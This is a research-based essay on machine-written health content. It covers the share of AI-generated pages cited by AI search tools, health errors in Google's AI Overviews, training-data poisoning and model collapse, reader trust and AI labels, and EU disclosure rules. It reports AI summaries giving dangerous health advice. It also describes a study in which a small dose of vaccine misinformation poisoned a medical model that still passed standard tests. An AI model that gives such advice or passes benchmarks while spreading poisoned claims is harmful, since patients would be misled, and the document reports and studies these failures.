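In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search tools cite machine-written pages. They put 712 questions about health, politics and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the same web pages ordinary users use. The 257 health questions came from people who had tried AI search tools in spring 2025. One person asked whether it was safe to combine Zofran, an anti-nausea drug, with the laxative bisacodyl. Another asked whether children should get their second measles shot early during an outbreak.

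The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from only 19,154 of them, because the rest included PDFs, videos and pages that had disappeared. The AI detector Pangram classified 3,056 of the readable pages (16%) as AI-generated. That figure leaves out 283 pages that Pangram rated only "possibly AI".

| Tool | Flagged share, all topics | Health pages cited | Health pages flagged | Flagged share, health |
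| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 27.8% | 2,072 | 655 | 31.6% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 1,744 | 316 | 18.1% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 1,972 | 237 | 12.0% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 3,121 | 200 | 6.4% |

The last column shows the share of each tool's cited health pages that were flagged. ChatGPT had the lowest share but cited about twice as many pages per answer as the others. An average ChatGPT answer would therefore include about one flagged page, and an average Copilot answer between two and three.

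For health as a whole, Allaham and Diakopoulos report 1,408 flagged pages out of 8,640, or 16.3%, the highest share of the three topics. The 8,640 includes unreadable pages, which makes the share too low. This is partly offset because the 1,408 probably counts some pages more than once. The figures for the three topics add up to 3,633, but only 3,056 different pages were flagged. If health pages were readable and double-counted at the same rates as the other pages, the detector flagged about 19% of the readable health pages.

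The true share is probably higher. Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts in a test, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of the readable pages across all topics were AI-generated.

Readers who followed the links would rarely have seen a disclosure of AI use. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand, across all three topics, and found none. Given the sample size, the true share of flagged pages with a disclosure is probably below 1.5%. The homepage of Factually, a frequently cited site, describes it as an "AI-powered research tool", but readers who follow a link to an article may never see the homepage.

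Copilot's most common source of flagged health pages was the website Biology Insights, where Pangram flagged all 41 pages that the four tools cited. For ChatGPT and Gemini, it was the research archive PubMed Central, where Pangram flagged 44 of 1,078 cited pages. For Perplexity, it was the discussion site Reddit. A flagged paper on PubMed Central may still report a sound trial, because much of the AI use in medical papers is probably language editing.

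Blocking the worst sites would help only a little. The 35 domains with the most flagged pages accounted for about a quarter of all flagged pages, and two thirds of the domains with any flagged pages had just one. Part of the problem may be that better pages are unavailable to AI search tools. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research that found reputable news sites were more likely than sites with misinformation to block AI companies' crawlers.

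The audit didn't test whether the flagged pages, or the answers that cited them, were accurate. Copilot and Gemini cited the most machine-written text, and they were also the only tools that gave misleading answers in Ying and colleagues' test of wrist-injury searches. This overlap is suggestive, but with only four tools, the same two would rank worst on both measures one time in six by chance.

A citation also doesn't show how much a page contributed to the answer. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 11,000 real queries in which Wikipedia had an outsized influence on the summaries' wording, while social media pages cited in AI Overviews contributed less than their citation count would suggest. Machine-written pages could therefore make up a larger or smaller share of the citations than of the answer's content.

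### Sources cited in Google's AI Overviews

Most other estimates come from companies with something to sell. Originality.ai, which also studied herbal remedy books on Amazon, ran its own AI detector on pages cited in Google's AI Overviews. Lambert reports the results for 29,000 real Bing queries about health and safety, finance, law or politics in *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*.

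The detector flagged 10.4% of the citations as AI-generated, classified 74.4% as human-written and couldn't classify the other 15.2%. Without the unclassifiable pages, the AI-generated share is about 12%. This is slightly below the 14.7% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found for Gemini, the Google model family that also writes the overviews. Lambert doesn't report a separate figure for health pages or the detector's error rate on them, and the article ends with an advertisement for the detector. Still, the result is more believable because it roughly agrees with Allaham and Diakopoulos's academic audit, which used a competitor's detector.

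Lambert also found that 52% of the citations in AI Overviews were to pages outside the top 100 ordinary results for the same query. The detector flagged 12.8% of those as machine-written, compared with 7.7% of the citations to pages within the top 100. AI Overviews therefore seem to bring up machine-written pages that almost nobody would have reached by scrolling.

Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that Google's AI overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. One of the researchers, Jonathan Gillham, founded Originality.ai. Machine-written pages may be newer, or may answer common questions more directly because their publishers wrote them for that purpose, so the result doesn't mean that Google prefers machine text as such.

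Ong (2025), in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, classified only 3.6% of the cited pages as "pure AI" and 87.8% as a mix. The title's claim depends on counting the mixed pages, some of which were as little as 1% AI-written. Counting only pages that Ahrefs' detector rated more than 70% AI-written gives a share of 11.5%, close to Lambert's. Ong also found no correlation (0.017) between the amount of AI text on a page and its position among the citations, which is some evidence against a preference for AI text.

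These studies suggest that roughly 10% to 20% of the readable pages cited by AI search tools are machine-written, though the share is higher for Copilot. Graphite found a share in the same range, 14%, among articles in ordinary Google results. The tools may make the problem somewhat worse, but they mostly seem to reflect what is on the web.

### The *Guardian* investigation

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that AI Overviews were giving people false and misleading health information. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the opposite of what these patients need. According to Gizmodo, the *Guardian* found that overviews about liver tests gave "masses of numbers, little context" and ignored the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and nationality, all of which affect what counts as normal. Someone with serious liver disease could have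 compared their results with these numbers, concluded that they were healthy and skipped a follow-up appointment.

Google then removed the overviews for two searches, one for the normal range for liver blood tests and the other for liver function tests. It told the *Guardian* that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate and high-quality websites supported it. Android Authority reports that a spokesperson also said the company makes "broad improvements" and acts under its policies where appropriate.

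Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, welcomed the removal but warned that asking in a different way could still produce a misleading overview. The Independent found that searching for "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced one, and Google said it was reviewing such cases. iAfrica reports that those overviews also disappeared within hours, although Google still offered to answer the same query in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Removing overviews one query at a time can't solve the problem, because people can ask about a liver test in hundreds of ways and a newspaper will check only a few of them.

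Google also says its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory reports in a later *Guardian* article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that no such warning appeared when people first saw the medical advice.

### Summarizing errors and inherited errors

*Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026) distinguishes between errors that a tool copies from a highly ranked page and errors that it makes when summarizing an accurate one. A reader can tell them apart by opening the cited page. If the page is accurate, the tool made the error, as when an AI Overview presented a gallstone diet as a cure and cited the Mayo Clinic article that debunked it. If the page has the same error, the tool copied it, as chatbots did with the invented disease bixonimania.

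Errors copied from a source page and errors made in summarizing need different remedies. Removing machine-written pages from the index could prevent some of the copied errors, but it would not have helped the gallstone patient, who needed a more accurate summary. Better summarizing would not correct the supplement shop's claim, because the tool would only repeat it more faithfully.

In *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, Mendès France (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews in France, where they launched in July 2026. All 24 overviews he collected recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne without warning readers about it, and one called it a "major work". Perronne lost his post as head of a hospital department in 2020 over statements that the Paris hospital system judged unworthy of his position, and 24 medical societies reject the idea of chronic Lyme disease that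 he defends. Booksellers and admirers praise the book, so Google's tool may have reflected some of its sources accurately while leaving out what a reader would need to judge them. This was an informal test by one writer, but the same result in all 24 overviews is unlikely to be due to chance.

To check how often AI overviews match their sources, Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, the pages contradicted the claim or each other, and for the other 7.0%, they didn't address it.

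Agnoli and colleagues found much worse results for health. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation and could be checked, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

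The two studies' results probably differ mostly because their questions did. Half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, and a match result is easier to summarize than the answer to a question about a child's head injury. The researchers also used different software to judge support, and Agnoli and colleagues' classifier was stricter than people were. They corrected their 56.7% figure for this, but based the correction on only 100 hand-checked statements.

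An unsupported statement can still be true, so Agnoli and colleagues measured accuracy separately. They used questions from HealthBench, a test for which doctors listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. A language model graded the overviews against these lists, and its grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as doctors' grades matched one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than false statements.

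For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. That is about 13% of all the overviews graded, although others may have contained errors the doctors hadn't anticipated. In emergencies, 94.9% of the overviews recommended care with the right urgency. HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, but the main results were similar for the shorter questions.

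The accuracy of the overviews had surprisingly little to do with their citations. Overviews whose statements matched the cited pages were no more accurate than the rest, and those with no citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. Scores were slightly higher when the cited pages did better on a set of quality criteria that includes medical credentials, but slightly lower when the pages did better on another quality measure, the *JAMA* benchmarks. One explanation is that Gemini writes mostly from what it learned in training and then finds pages that seem to fit, though Agnoli and colleagues couldn't test this. The cited pages may also have been outdated or unhelpful.

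If that explanation is right, a machine-written page cited in an AI answer may do less harm than it seems to, because the answer would have been much the same without it. The text that models are trained on would then matter more. Nobody seems to have traced false claims from machine-written health pages into AI answers on a large scale, so we don't know what share of the errors in those answers comes from such pages.

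### Machine text in the training data of later models

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, which now includes the output of earlier models. A false claim can therefore pass from one model to an article and then to a later model. Claims spread more slowly this way than through live search, which can pick up a new page within days, but they are harder to remove. Deleting a page removes it from search results, but a model that has already learned the claim may keep repeating it.

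Lambert argues that AI Overviews speed up this loop because the machine-written pages they cite become more visible, and so more likely to end up in training data. That is plausible, but the article includes no evidence for it. Developers collect pages in bulk, so a page can be included even if few people read it.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024, describes the best-known experiment on repeated training. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. The models first lost rare information and later produced repetitive nonsense. This suggests that models would lose knowledge about rare diseases and unusual side effects before knowledge about the flu.

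The experiment was harsher than the real web because the machine text replaced the human text. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each round of machine text to the human text instead of replacing it, and the models didn't collapse. The web is closer to this second setup because old pages stay online. Even by the higher web-wide estimate from Visokay and colleagues, about three quarters of pages have no substantial AI writing.

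Mixing human text into a model's training data protects its general quality but doesn't necessarily correct a specific false claim, such as the wrong dose for one drug. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with vaccine misinformation, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. Another language model had written the false text, about 2,000 articles, for $5. In the same study, models trained on false medical text did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

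These articles were deliberately false and all pushed the same message, so they resemble an organized campaign more than the output of ordinary content farms. Careless publishers make scattered mistakes that often contradict one another, and many accurate pages contradict them too. The risk from these publishers is probably highest for obscure subjects, where a handful of machine-written pages could make up most of the text available to a model.

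Developers can try to filter machine-written text out of their training data, but detectors miss much of the output of some recent models. Even a perfect filter would remove accurate AI-edited papers while keeping false claims that people wrote. Filtering for reliability makes more sense. Developers can give more weight to medical journals and official guidelines, or check a model's answers afterwards. Alber and colleagues compared answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

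So far, the loop doesn't seem to have made models worse overall. They have become more accurate on medical questions since 2023, even as the share of machine text on the web has grown. This is good evidence against a general collapse, but few tests cover rare diseases and obscure herbs, so little is known about accuracy on those topics.

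## What readers believe, and what an AI label changes

A false health article can hurt readers only if they believe it and act on it. Most machine-written articles carry no AI label, so experiments that hide the author come closest to what people experience online.

### Recognizing machine-written health text

People identify machine-written health text about as accurately as they would by guessing. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) tested 697 people on 220 short Twitter-style posts. Real users had written half of them, and GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, had written the rest. Eight of the 11 topics concerned health, including vaccines and autism, homeopathy for cancer, and antibiotics for viral infections.

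Participants correctly judged whether a post was written by GPT-3 or a person 50% of the time. They tended to assume that a person had written it, so they recognized 63% of the human posts but only 37% of GPT-3's. Taking the test also lowered their confidence in their ability to spot AI text, from about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, before they had seen their results.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found the same with answers to medical questions. They showed 98 people answers written by doctors and by GPT-3. Participants correctly identified the source of 50–53% of each kind, and rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

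The texts in both experiments were no longer than about 45 words. A full article gives readers more clues, but the added length may not help much. Spitale and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-3 in which people got 52% right on articles of about 500 words. Readers have seen far more AI text since then and may have learned to recognize some of its patterns, though newer models also write better.

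### Belief in unlabeled text

Spitale and colleagues also asked whether each post was true. The average shares of correct answers were:

| | Written by people | Written by GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True posts | 72% | 84% |
| False posts | 92% | 89% |

Participants believed 11% of GPT-3's false posts and 8% of the human ones, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3's advantage was about four times as large for true posts, with participants wrongly rejecting 16% of its posts and 28% of those by real users. In this test, a health agency would have gained more from using the model than someone spreading falsehoods would.

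Readers are probably worse at spotting false claims than the experiment suggests. Participants knew that some posts were false, and many of the topics were well-known myths. A wrong dose in an otherwise sensible article would give readers far fewer clues.

Shekar and colleagues tested less familiar material. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. Another 96 people then rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them:

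| Average rating | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more than the doctors' by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate difference. They trusted its low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors', and the gap could easily be chance. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could also be chance.

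The low-accuracy result is worrying, but it doesn't show that people trust machines too much compared with doctors. There was no comparison group of inaccurate answers by doctors, and readers might have believed those just as readily. An answer could also count as "low accuracy" without any physician calling it wrong, for example if three chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes".

The doctors' answers were also easy to improve on. One reply about taping fingers for football has several typos and is hard to follow, while GPT-3's reply is tidy. Readers may simply have preferred clear prose. If so, an edited hospital page would have done better than these forum replies. That preference would still be a problem for health articles, because a model can write a false article as clearly as a true one.

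### Trust in the source

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers show people the same text and change only the stated author. A label can affect people's trust in the source, belief in the claim, intention to act on it, and ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Readers' trust in a source and their willingness to rely on what it says don't always change together. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes one in which people who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but thought no less of the advice and were just as willing to use or share it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* measures trust in AI separately from reliance on a misleading article, because someone who generally trusts AI may still not rely on a particular false claim.

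AI labels most consistently lower trust in the source. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults three fictional conversations about cholesterol, chest discomfort and egg freezing. They attributed the advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated the human nurse's competence at 5.6 out of 7, the AI nurse's at 4.8 and ChatGPT's at 4.9. Both AI sources still scored above the midpoint, so participants did not see them as incompetent.

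Some readers may even see the word "AI" as a recommendation. Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism by asking people how strongly they agreed with statements such as that home remedies are often better than what a doctor prescribes. The more strongly people agreed, the more competent they found the AI nurse, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear in ratings of ChatGPT. But people who prefer home remedies are also the likely buyers of herbal remedy books, so an AI label might deter them less than other readers.

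Clinics have reason to worry about disclosing their use of AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3 wrote highly effective vaccine messages, but that people liked them less when the label named AI rather than a human authority such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* gives indirect evidence of how patients might react to AI-drafted replies from a clinic. In that study, 1,276 adults rated a doctor, and some of them read that the doctor used AI.

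Even using AI for administrative work, probably the closest match to drafting messages, lowered the doctor's average trust rating from 3.88 to 3.66 and willingness to book an appointment from 3.61 to 3.32. But these people were judging a doctor they didn't know, and a patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years may not care who drafted a message about a prescription.

### Belief and intention to act

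*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, fear of public places and acid reflux. The researchers attributed the advice to a doctor, to AI, or to AI and a doctor together.

Participants in the first experiment rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when they thought it came from AI. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the doctor's version would rate the advice higher than a randomly chosen reader of the AI version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. In the second experiment, which used a representative British sample, people were also at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow advice that involved AI. The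 label did not change how easy they found the text to understand.

Their behavior changed less than their ratings. At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice, and about 19% did in both the doctor and the AI groups. Saving a link takes little effort, and someone may want to try an AI tool without trusting it, so this is weak evidence about what people would do with real medical advice.

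Landrum and colleagues found a similar effect on belief. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it came from the human nurse, 3.21 from ChatGPT and 3.13 from the AI nurse. They also agreed slightly less that the patient should follow the AI sources' advice, by about 0.15 points on a four-point scale.

The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as the label did. For the cholesterol and chest discomfort questions, half of the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice 0.34 points less credible overall, and 0.48 points less credible for chest discomfort alone. An AI-written article that matches what readers already believe may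 therefore convince many of them even when it is labeled.

Other experiments found no effect on belief. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for four public policies, one of them about importing medicines. They told some of the 1,601 American participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that shift by 0.11 points, with a plausible range from −1.73 to 1.96, so it could have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it.

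*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. The effect was strongest when the comparison was with a human expert. But in *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, source labels did not significantly change how effective young people found anti-vaping advertisements.

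The results differ partly because the studies covered different topics. A policy message gives arguments that readers can judge for themselves, while a patient who asks about a colonoscopy mostly has to trust whoever answers. Reis and colleagues also asked people to rate the advice, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured how far people changed their minds.

For published articles, the most useful comparison is between an AI label and no label. Reis and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues compared AI with a doctor or nurse, so their results combine the negative effect of the word "AI" with the positive effect of a medical title. Articles on supplement blogs often have no medical author, so an AI label wouldn't replace a medical title. Gallegos and colleagues included an unlabeled version, and their results suggest that adding a label to an anonymous article would change belief very little.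 Their messages weren't medical advice, though, so the effect on a health article could be larger.

### Telling true from false

A label can lower belief without improving readers' judgment. Suppose people read 100 machine-written articles, of which 80 are accurate, and believe 80% of the accurate ones and 40% of the false ones. They believe 64 accurate articles and eight false ones. If an AI label lowers both rates by ten percentage points, they believe 56 accurate articles and six false ones. The label has prevented two false beliefs at the cost of eight true ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

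In this example, the label would still be worthwhile only if a false belief were more than four times as harmful as a missed true one. The label is more useful when more of the articles are wrong. If half were false, it would prevent five false beliefs and five true ones. A general warning therefore makes more sense on a content farm than on a hospital's site.

People online already tend to doubt too much rather than too little. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, which found that people more often reject true information than accept false information. Participants in Spitale and colleagues' study likewise rejected 22% of true posts and believed 9% of false ones.

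An AI label may make readers worse at judging which health posts are accurate. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated rumors that experts had debunked. Each of 433 participants saw all eight, some with a red notice that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI". Participants found accurate posts less credible when they carried the notice, and false posts more credible.

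People who don't know what to make of the label may become less sure of their own judgment, which would move both ratings toward the middle. The choice of posts may also have contributed, since the false ones had all scored between 1.5 and 2.5 out of 5 for credibility in a pretest and had more room to rise than to fall. Lin and Zhang also point out that Chinese audiences view AI more favorably than Western ones, and a label might reassure such readers. The study used only eight posts, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a rule on it.

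Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found something similar when they changed the whole format. They showed 405 people in Poland the same two true and two false health claims as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication. The average credibility ratings, out of 5, were:

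| Shown as | True texts | False texts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

Readers were best at telling true claims from false ones in the article format. Attributing the text to ChatGPT left belief in the true claims almost unchanged but made the false ones more credible. The AI label alone can't explain this, because the forum post had an even larger effect. The formats also differed in other ways, such as the photograph in the article and the forum post's username, which suggested health expertise.

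If the result holds more widely, people are most critical of a false claim when they read it in an article, which is how most AI-written text reaches them. Readers lose that advantage when an AI search tool turns the article into a reply. But articles don't fully protect readers, since false claims in them still scored 2.17, well above the lowest possible rating of 1.

### Unlabeled text next to labeled text

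If some texts carry AI labels, readers may assume that the rest are human-written and reliable. Researchers first saw a similar problem with fact-checking labels, which can make unchecked stories seem true.

The most direct test, *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, uses images. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six posts had real photographs and six had pictures made or altered by AI. Two thirds of the participants saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. Everyone judged whether the events in each post had really happened.

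The labels lowered belief in the labeled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabeled ones by about a fifth as much. Part of that increase was harmless because some of the unlabeled pictures were genuine photographs.

A small increase in belief can add up when most AI-written text has no label. If the ratio of one to five also held for articles, labeling one false article would lower belief in it by about as much as it raised belief in five unlabeled false articles combined. Researchers who audited American newspapers found about 28 unlabeled articles with detected AI use for each labeled one. At that ratio, labels could do more harm than good. But this is a worst case, because it assumes that a reader who rarely sees labels reacts as strongly to an unlabeled article as one who has just seen three labels.

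Readers also may not take a missing label as a sign of human authorship. When Gallegos and colleagues told people nothing about a message's author, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The assumption that unlabeled text is human-written might grow stronger if labels became common enough for readers to expect them. No comparable experiment seems to have tested this with health articles.

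### How a text was made and whether anyone checked it

A "written with AI" label describes how a text was produced. For a patient deciding whether to follow the text's advice, it is more useful to know whether someone competent checked it. An AI draft that a cardiologist corrected line by line may be safer than a human-written post by a supplement seller.

Readers don't seem to give much credit for a doctor's review of AI-written advice. Reis and colleagues told a third of their participants that the advice came from AI and a doctor together. In the second experiment, they specified that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answers. People still rated this advice as less reliable than advice from a doctor alone, and in the first experiment they rated it no higher than advice from AI alone. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them, so the joint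 label was the accurate one for every participant.

Shekar and colleagues found the same preference in a third experiment, with 100 people. Participants trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they were labeled "AI" or "Doctor assisted by A.I." The labels had little effect on most other ratings, and the "Doctor" label didn't increase trust in the low-accuracy answers.

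Experts may also judge a text by its label. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to compare GPT-3's answers with doctors' answers. Those who knew the source rated GPT-3's lower, while a separate group who didn't know it saw no significant difference. The groups had only three and six physicians, so differences in how strictly each person rates could explain some of this. The result still suggests that reviewers might be harder on a draft marked as AI-written, which could be useful if they also check it more carefully.

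A review label might work better with more precise wording. "Reviewed by a doctor" could mean that the doctor read every line or only glanced at the headline. Reis and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a combination of human and AI much more after being assured that humans would always make the decisions.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the label "AI-generated" with the label "Misleading", which came with text saying that the post contained AI media and might mislead. Both labels lowered belief in the labeled pictures. A publisher can add "AI-generated" automatically, but someone has to judge the content before labeling it "Misleading". For health articles, that person would need medical knowledge, and it would make more sense to correct the error than to publish it with a warning.

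A claim of review is also easy to fake or exaggerate, as the fact-checking notice on the faulty testosterone article in *Men's Journal* showed. A review label is therefore useful only if readers can verify it, for example by looking up the qualifications of the doctor it names. None of these experiments tested whether a review label helps readers tell true health articles from false ones.

### What Americans expect from AI text

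Most of the 303 US adults surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues thought they were encountering incorrect information and hallucinations more often as AI content spread. They report that 75.1% leaned toward agreement, 14.3% were neutral and 20.6% leaned toward disagreement. These figures add up to 110%, so at least one is a misprint. The total would be 100% if disagreement were 10.6%, or if agreement were 65.1%, which would still be a clear majority.

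The same researchers found no sign of such a decline when they checked facts on web pages, though that test could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. The survey is also inconclusive, because participants responded to a statement that already linked AI with falsehoods, and some may have been thinking of a chatbot's mistakes or of news stories about AI.

Attitudes to AI also influenced the answers. Excluding neutral answers, 91.3% of people with an unfavorable view of AI agreed across the survey's six statements about AI's effects on the web, compared with 71.1% of the rest. Agreement was also higher among people who rarely use AI (88.3%) than among regular users (76.2%).

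This kind of worry may lead people to want AI labels, but Dolezal and colleagues didn't ask about labels. Someone who believes that AI text is unreliable might want labels so they can avoid such text, or might already distrust everything online and ignore labels.

### Evidence of harm to readers

There seems to be no well-documented case of a published machine-written health text causing an injury. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) treat belief, changed behavior and clinical harm as separate outcomes, because evidence of one doesn't establish the next. They found very little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behavior or to clinical harm.

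The closest evidence concerns misinformation in general. Baydili and colleagues cite a randomized study by Loomba and colleagues in which seeing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. AI-written claims could plausibly have the same effect, since readers find them about as believable as human-written ones. Nan points out that models often add a causal story to a false claim, and that such stories strongly influence how people see risks. But Loomba and colleagues measured intentions soon after exposure, and people don't always do what they intend.

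The lack of documented injuries from AI-written health articles is only weak evidence that the articles are safe. To trace an injury to an article, an investigator would have to find the page, establish that a model wrote it, show that the patient read and followed it, and rule out other causes. The patient may not remember which site the advice came from. Without an AI label, establishing that a model wrote the page depends on a detector or the publisher's admission.

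Harm could be real but spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose, using invented rates, that a million people read a false claim about a supplement, 10% believe it, 5% of those take the supplement and 1% of those suffer a serious side effect. That would be 50 injuries, scattered among hospitals whose doctors have no reason to connect them. The best-known cases of faulty machine text were exposed by journalists, buyers and researchers who examined the text, not by doctors who treated someone it had hurt.

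Harm after chatbot advice is easier to trace because people know they used a chatbot, usually asked about their own situation, and may still have the conversation in their account. Researchers can therefore ask them what they did next. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland, recruited mainly through Instagram. One question was whether they had ever given up a medical visit because an AI answer suggested they didn't need one.

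Of the respondents, 428 had used AI before a visit and said they hadn't told the doctor. Of these, 235 said AI had never led them to skip a visit. The other 193 said it had, couldn't remember or preferred not to say. Wójcik and colleagues warn against treating skipped visits as harm, because some may have been unnecessary. The sample also overrepresents people interested in AI, and the survey didn't confirm that respondents later saw a doctor.

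Even so, 82.5% of those who had used AI before a visit said they hadn't told the doctor, so doctors may often not hear about AI advice that patients know they received. Doctors are even less likely to learn that AI wrote an unlabeled article, because the patient can't tell them.

A chatbot's bad answer usually reaches one person, though it may be dangerously specific to that person's symptoms or medication. A bad article gives every reader the same general advice and can mislead people for years. But because the article is public, a specialist can find the errors and the publisher can correct them for later readers.

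## Rules on disclosing machine-written health text

Few laws require an AI label on a published health article. The EU's AI Act requires one unless someone has properly reviewed the text. China's labeling rules cover AI-written text that people post online, even if someone has reviewed it. California's two main AI disclosure laws don't cover such articles.

To compare the rules, suppose a language model drafts an article on which painkillers are safe to take with blood thinners. An editor without medical training skims it for typos and publishes it on a commercial health website.

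### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Two of its rules affect text. One applies to companies that provide AI systems, and the other applies to businesses that publish the output.

Providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. The rule exempts standard editing, which, according to the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026), covers grammar correction, light polishing and translation, but not summaries or rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

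Readers can't see such a mark, so publishers have a separate duty to add a visible label. It applies when they use AI to generate or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The painkiller article almost certainly qualifies, because the guidelines list public health and consumer safety as matters of public interest. One of their examples is a lifestyle website's article on how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. Most advertising copy is exempt, but the guidelines don't extend that exemption to product descriptions with health claims, so a machine-written claim that a supplement lowers blood sugar probably needs a label too.

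The main exception, in the wording that ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act* reproduces, has two conditions. The text must have gone through "human review or editorial control", and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines set a fairly high standard for the first condition:

- Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text, and it must include fact-checking.
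- Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice.
- A grammar check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count.
- If AI substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

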